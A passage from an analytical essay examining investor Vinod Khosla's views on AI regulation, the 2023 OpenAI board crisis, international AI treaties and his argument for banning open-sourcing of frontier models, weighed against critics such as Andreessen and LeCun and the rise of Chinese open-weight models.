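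His objection about China is stronger. If American laboratories had paused alone, they could have lost much of their lead. The letter asked every laboratory to stop, but it had no way to make Chinese companies comply. By September 2026, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had quickly agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). A desire to catch up cannot easily explain that call, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already ahead.

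Khosla was even more hostile toward effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, the company's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Khosla posted on X that his firm wanted Altman back but would support him in whatever he did next.

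Within three days Khosla had also published an op-ed in The Information. He wrote that the board members' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed free doctors and tutors for the whole world. He mocked the job title of one director, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and argued that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. Altman returned within days. In December Khosla said misinformed directors had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions" and the company was much better off than a month earlier.

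The evidence does little to support his explanation. Toner and Tasha McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, but they needed two more votes to remove Altman. Those votes came from Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal, which supports Khosla's view that the board made a mistake.

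Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. That month she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, a commentary in Scientific American, had blamed Khosla and other rich men for stripping a nonprofit of its power because they disliked its decision. Khosla's later argument about Zuckerberg and Xi makes his position harder to defend, because it relies on boards to restrain powerful executives and he had condemned a board that tried to do so.

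In 2025, Sacks went further than Khosla and accused the charitable funder Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" to frighten the public about AI. According to Fortune (2025), the funder replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

### What he wants governments to do

Khosla accepts some regulation, but his rule is "no regulation before its time", and for now he wants to avoid anything that would slow American companies down. He wants the federal government to spend more on safety research and universities to devote a substantial part of their research to it. He would also require features such as "off switches" once researchers have tested them.

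California's SB 1047 would have been a good test of which AI safety rules Khosla accepts. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *In Support of SB 1047* that Russell, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Khosla's essay, published the same month, proposes off switches but does not mention the bill.

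Khosla calls AI treaties "a fool's errand" because, he says, other countries can see when someone uses a nuclear or biological weapon but cannot see how someone uses AI. He is right that a government could secretly run a propaganda bot. But a treaty could instead limit the training of frontier models, which takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such a limit in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model as it trained, and inspectors would compare those copies with the developer's account of the training.

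Baker and colleagues reviewed this and other methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and concluded that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against attacks. Khosla is therefore right that nobody could confidently enforce such a treaty today, but wrong to treat this as permanent. Governments could develop the tools with some of the safety money he wants them to spend.

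Cooperation can also begin without verification. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The channel doesn't limit either country's AI, but it could help the two countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

Khosla said in March 2026 that he "mostly" agreed with Trump's approach to AI, although he opposes most of the administration's other policies. In July, after a Chinese model topped a coding leaderboard, he agreed with Sacks that overregulation was how America would lose the race. He added that immigration policy was "scaring away brilliant talent", according to TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (2026). He has long wanted the United States to give automatic visas to people who earn a PhD there. He has also called for strong export controls,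 while Trump has rolled back some restrictions on technology sales to China and considered letting Nvidia sell AI chips there in exchange for a share of the revenue, as Gordon reported.

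## Why does he oppose open-sourcing frontier models, and does the argument hold?

Khosla wants export controls on AI models as well as on chips. In a Bloomberg interview about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said the United States should control state-of-the-art AI "as closely as we control nuclear technology" (CEOInterviews, *Vinod Khosla on AI export controls*). Anyone abroad can download open weights, so publishing a frontier model would defeat such controls. He told the same program that he is still "a big fan" of open source in almost every other area, including less advanced AI (CEOInterviews, *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*).

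### The exchange with Andreessen

Musk's lawsuit also set off Khosla's best-known argument on the subject. Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement by working closely with Microsoft and no longer open-sourcing its work. Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, called the suit "sour grapes" and wrote on X, "if you can't innovate, litigate". Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, described the quarrel that followed over the weekend of March 2. According to PBS, a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, though Musk vowed to appeal.

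When Khosla defended OpenAI, Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. He added that AI was more serious for national security.

The next day Andreessen took the comparison literally. He wrote that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI should have vetted staff, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead, he said, it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug storage devices into laptops. He assumed that China was already "getting nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. He wrote that the obvious conclusion was that the government must nationalize OpenAI immediately.

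Andreessen then called every part of this absurd. He had taken Khosla's comparison to a conclusion neither of them wanted in order to discredit it. He argued that AI is math, not a weapon, and that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should all be free to work on it. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported that he also called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians".

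Musk joined in to say that a foreign state could easily steal OpenAI's work. LeCun wrote that nobody was asking governments to ban closed AI, while some people were "heavily lobbying" them to ban or limit open AI. Khosla conceded that the leading AI developers should receive national help with cyber protection and that the government should require them to be protected. Closed models preserve a lead only if nobody can steal them, so his position depends on that protection working.

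### Did he seek a legal ban?

Andreessen's accusation was accurate for the most capable models. In December 2024 Khosla said he had been "lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models" well before the idea of treating AI as a military secret became popular that summer. He told Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, that he had spent two years talking to politicians of both parties and had also spoken to the CIA and a national security adviser. In May 2024 he made the Manhattan Project comparison at the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together lawmakers and technology executives. He appeared there with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, in a session published as Upstream's *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024).

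Khosla told Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, that the United States should stop companies from open-sourcing their most advanced models but leave all other models alone. He named no bill in either interview, and he did not explain how a law would define the most advanced models. The best model of one year is ordinary a year or two later, so under such a ban a company would only have to wait until better models appeared before publishing a model's weights.

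Khosla also told Joaquin about a milder approach. He praised OpenAI for holding back a new model for a month or two so that national security officials could examine it, and he thought this might let open-source AI coexist with national security. Even then, he did not want American companies to give China their newest technology, and he would prefer that the Chinese "published their research and we didn't".

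Any such ban is hard to reconcile with his rule of "no regulation before its time". He opposes rules that slow American developers, but a ban on open weights would restrict the ones whose business depends on publishing them, such as Meta in 2024. He could defend the exception by saying that it limits what companies give away but not what they build. The ban would still be a major federal restriction to address a risk whose size is disputed, which is what he objects to when others propose safety laws.

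### What publishing the weights gives away

Khosla argues that open-sourcing a frontier model gives rivals for free what an American company paid heavily to create, and that the company can never take the weights back. He thinks giving away that lead matters because the country ahead in AI will spread its political system. At a Stanford event reported in APARC's *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, he said that open-sourcing lets foreign countries benefit from a technology without contributing to it or changing their values.

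He is largely right about the downside of open-sourcing, and in one respect the Manhattan Project comparison understates it. A country that obtained the plans for an atomic bomb would still have to produce the uranium or plutonium, while model weights are the finished product and work as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips.

Those chips are a real limit, though. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Weights also don't reveal the data and methods that produced them, so downloading them helps a rival use today's model more than it helps build the next one. It does help somewhat with building, since developers can train open models further. For example, the Chinese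 company DeepSeek based two of the smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama models.

A developer also cannot recall weights once it has published them, whereas it can correct a closed model, block a dangerous user or withdraw the model altogether. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November, and it cannot stop criminals from using them or training the missing skills back in.

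This is a better argument against open weights than the one Khosla usually makes, because it would apply even without competition from China. But it gives little support to an American ban, because Moonshot would not have had to obey one.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker on what secrecy protects. The United States kept the bomb secret because of its destructive power, while most of what Khosla wants to protect is an economic advantage. American companies also sell access to their models worldwide, which nobody did with the bomb. In his September 2024 essay, Khosla called the nuclear analogy "somewhat misplaced" when people apply it to the risk of human extinction. Nuclear weapons have clear and immediate destructive power, he wrote, while AI is a tool that people can design for particular purposes. He can still consistently use the analogy for national secrets.

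### How much leaks from closed models?

The Manhattan Project did not keep its secrets either. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, helped the Soviet Union build its own sooner. If China already had every American model, as Andreessen assumed, keeping the weights private would only deprive everyone else of them.

Andreessen offered no evidence for the nightly downloads, and later events make them look unlikely. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its models on the answers of American chatbots, which Chinese companies would not have needed to do if they had full access to American code and weights.

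DeepSeek released R1 on January 20 and said it cost only $5.6 million to train. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost more than 17 percent of its market value in one day. OpenAI then accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had allegedly trained on a huge set of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek denied it, according to Princeton CITP's *It Wasn't Me*.

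OpenAI was cautious, saying it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI accuses China of stealing its content*, 2025). Sacks, then the AI czar, was more definite, as the title of Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) shows. OpenAI's statement does not establish how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's engineers clearly did a lot of work of their own.

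Distillation is still a serious problem for Khosla's argument because it doesn't require stealing weights. Anyone who can ask a closed model enough questions can use its answers to train another model. OpenAI does not offer its main models in mainland China, but people there can still use them through an account or intermediary elsewhere.

Khosla saw part of this problem. He told Albergotti in October 2024 that outsiders could reverse engineer some models and not others. As an example of caution, he said OpenAI's new reasoning model would not explain how it reached a conclusion, because the explanation might contain hints about the technology. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a little more than three months later.

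Keeping weights closed still offers some protection, because distillation takes time and money, transfers only part of a model's ability, and leaves the copier dependent on someone else's progress. Stronger security and limits on suspicious accounts could slow copying further. But if copying takes a few months, a ban on open weights can protect a lead of only a few months. Whether that lead is worth protecting depends on how much damage the ban does elsewhere.

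### China's lead in open weights

In 2024 Khosla and Andreessen were mostly arguing about American models that China might take. By late 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese. Kimi K3 beat the current models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost about 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). TNW reported that it came third on a general index of ability. In December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a similar index (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best closed American models are still some months ahead overall.

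China's progress weakens one reason for the ban. American releases could help China catch up when Chinese models were much worse, but a Chinese company now gains little from an American model that is no better than one it can already download from Moonshot. Only the few American models clearly stronger than K3.1 Pro would give China something new, and their owners already keep them closed. A ban would therefore mostly guard against a company such as Meta openly releasing a model that strong.

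Khosla's comparison also leaves out a drawback of American restraint. When the United States kept its bomb designs secret, no other country was giving such designs away. If American companies keep their good models closed, developers who want open weights can use Chinese ones, and many do. Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, as Gordon reported. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of a wider trend. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

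The chairs called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models, which is close to what Andreessen's side had been asking for.

Andreessen's firm had warned of something like this. Its chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, argued in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech* that restricting open source could cost the United States its lead in AI. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, said in October 2025 that open-source AI was "China's game right now", though he thought Western companies could recover (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026) attributes China's rapid progress partly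 to its embrace of open source. If that is right, openness can help the country that practices it as well as the rivals who copy its work.

The popularity of Chinese models is a bigger problem for Khosla than for most people, given his theory of influence. A Chinese model is an obvious choice for a poor country that wants the cheap AI doctors and tutors he describes, because a ministry can download it, adapt it to local languages and run it on its own computers. An American closed model may be better, but its owner can raise the price or cut off access. Publishing the weights also helps Moonshot, since other companies can run K3 when Moonshot's own computers can't meet demand.

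The influence that China gets in return is easy to exaggerate. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't have to send patient data to China, and it can retrain or replace the model. Chinese developers can build political bias or hidden flaws into a model, but they can't switch it off once they have published the weights. Open weights therefore give users independence from China, just as they give China independence from the United States.

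Khosla responded to Kimi K3 by agreeing with Sacks about overregulation and blaming immigration policy. He did not renew his call for a ban. In July 2025, he had already called immigration policy the biggest threat to America's competitiveness in AI, ahead of electricity shortages, according to GeekWire. If he is right, attracting good researchers would do more for the American lead than withholding model weights.

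Sacks was also complaining about proposals for the federal government to approve frontier models before release. Khosla's agreement with him is hard to reconcile with a ban on publishing weights, because an official would have to decide which releases are too advanced.

### Is he protecting OpenAI?

LeCun has said that Khosla's skepticism about open models is "understandable" because he is "quite paranoid about China" and "heavily invested in OpenAI". Khosla accepted that he was paranoid but replied that his investment didn't affect his opinions, just as his tax status didn't affect his views on taxes. As proof, he cited his lobbying for a higher tax on carried interest, the share of profits that fund managers receive, although the venture capital industry's trade association opposes the increase. The exchange appears in The Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On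 My Opinions'*.

The tax example shows that Khosla sometimes argues against his own interest, but not that he is doing so here. Free models as good as OpenAI's would limit what OpenAI can charge. TNW reported that the investor Gavin Baker called K3 bad news for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for the rest of the industry. A ban on open frontier models would have protected OpenAI from American competitors, regardless of its effect on China.

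His critics had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was then publishing its models, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Khosla was at least worried about open research before he had a stake. We can't tell from either side's interests whether open weights help China, but those interests are a good reason to demand evidence from both. Khosla has offered much less evidence about what a ban would achieve than about why China is dangerous.

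Khosla's record with open technology is also consistent with opposing open source only for the most advanced AI. He told LeCun that Sun had done more than anyone to start open source, citing its Network File System, which lets computers share files over a network. He also mentioned GitLab, an open-source software company that his firm backed. Khosla Ventures has invested in Sarvam AI in India and Sakana AI in Japan, which have both released open-weight models.

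Sun's history helps explain why Moonshot gives its weights away. A young company can use openness to win customers from larger rivals with closed products, as Sun did in the 1980s. Khosla was the challenger then, but in AI he has backed the company others are trying to catch.

A ban would also undermine one of his own reasons for not fearing AI. In the 2024 essay he dismisses the idea of a single AI overlord because he expects "a diversity of AIs, each serving different interests" to stop anyone from gathering too much power. Open weights are one of the most direct ways to get that diversity. LeCun compares them to Linux and Wikipedia, and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz warned in July 2026 of a few frontier laboratories coming to dominate AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, in *Ben Horowitz*). Competing closed companies could provide some diversity too, but they could all refuse service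 to the same people, and under Khosla's rule nobody outside them could run a frontier model without their permission.
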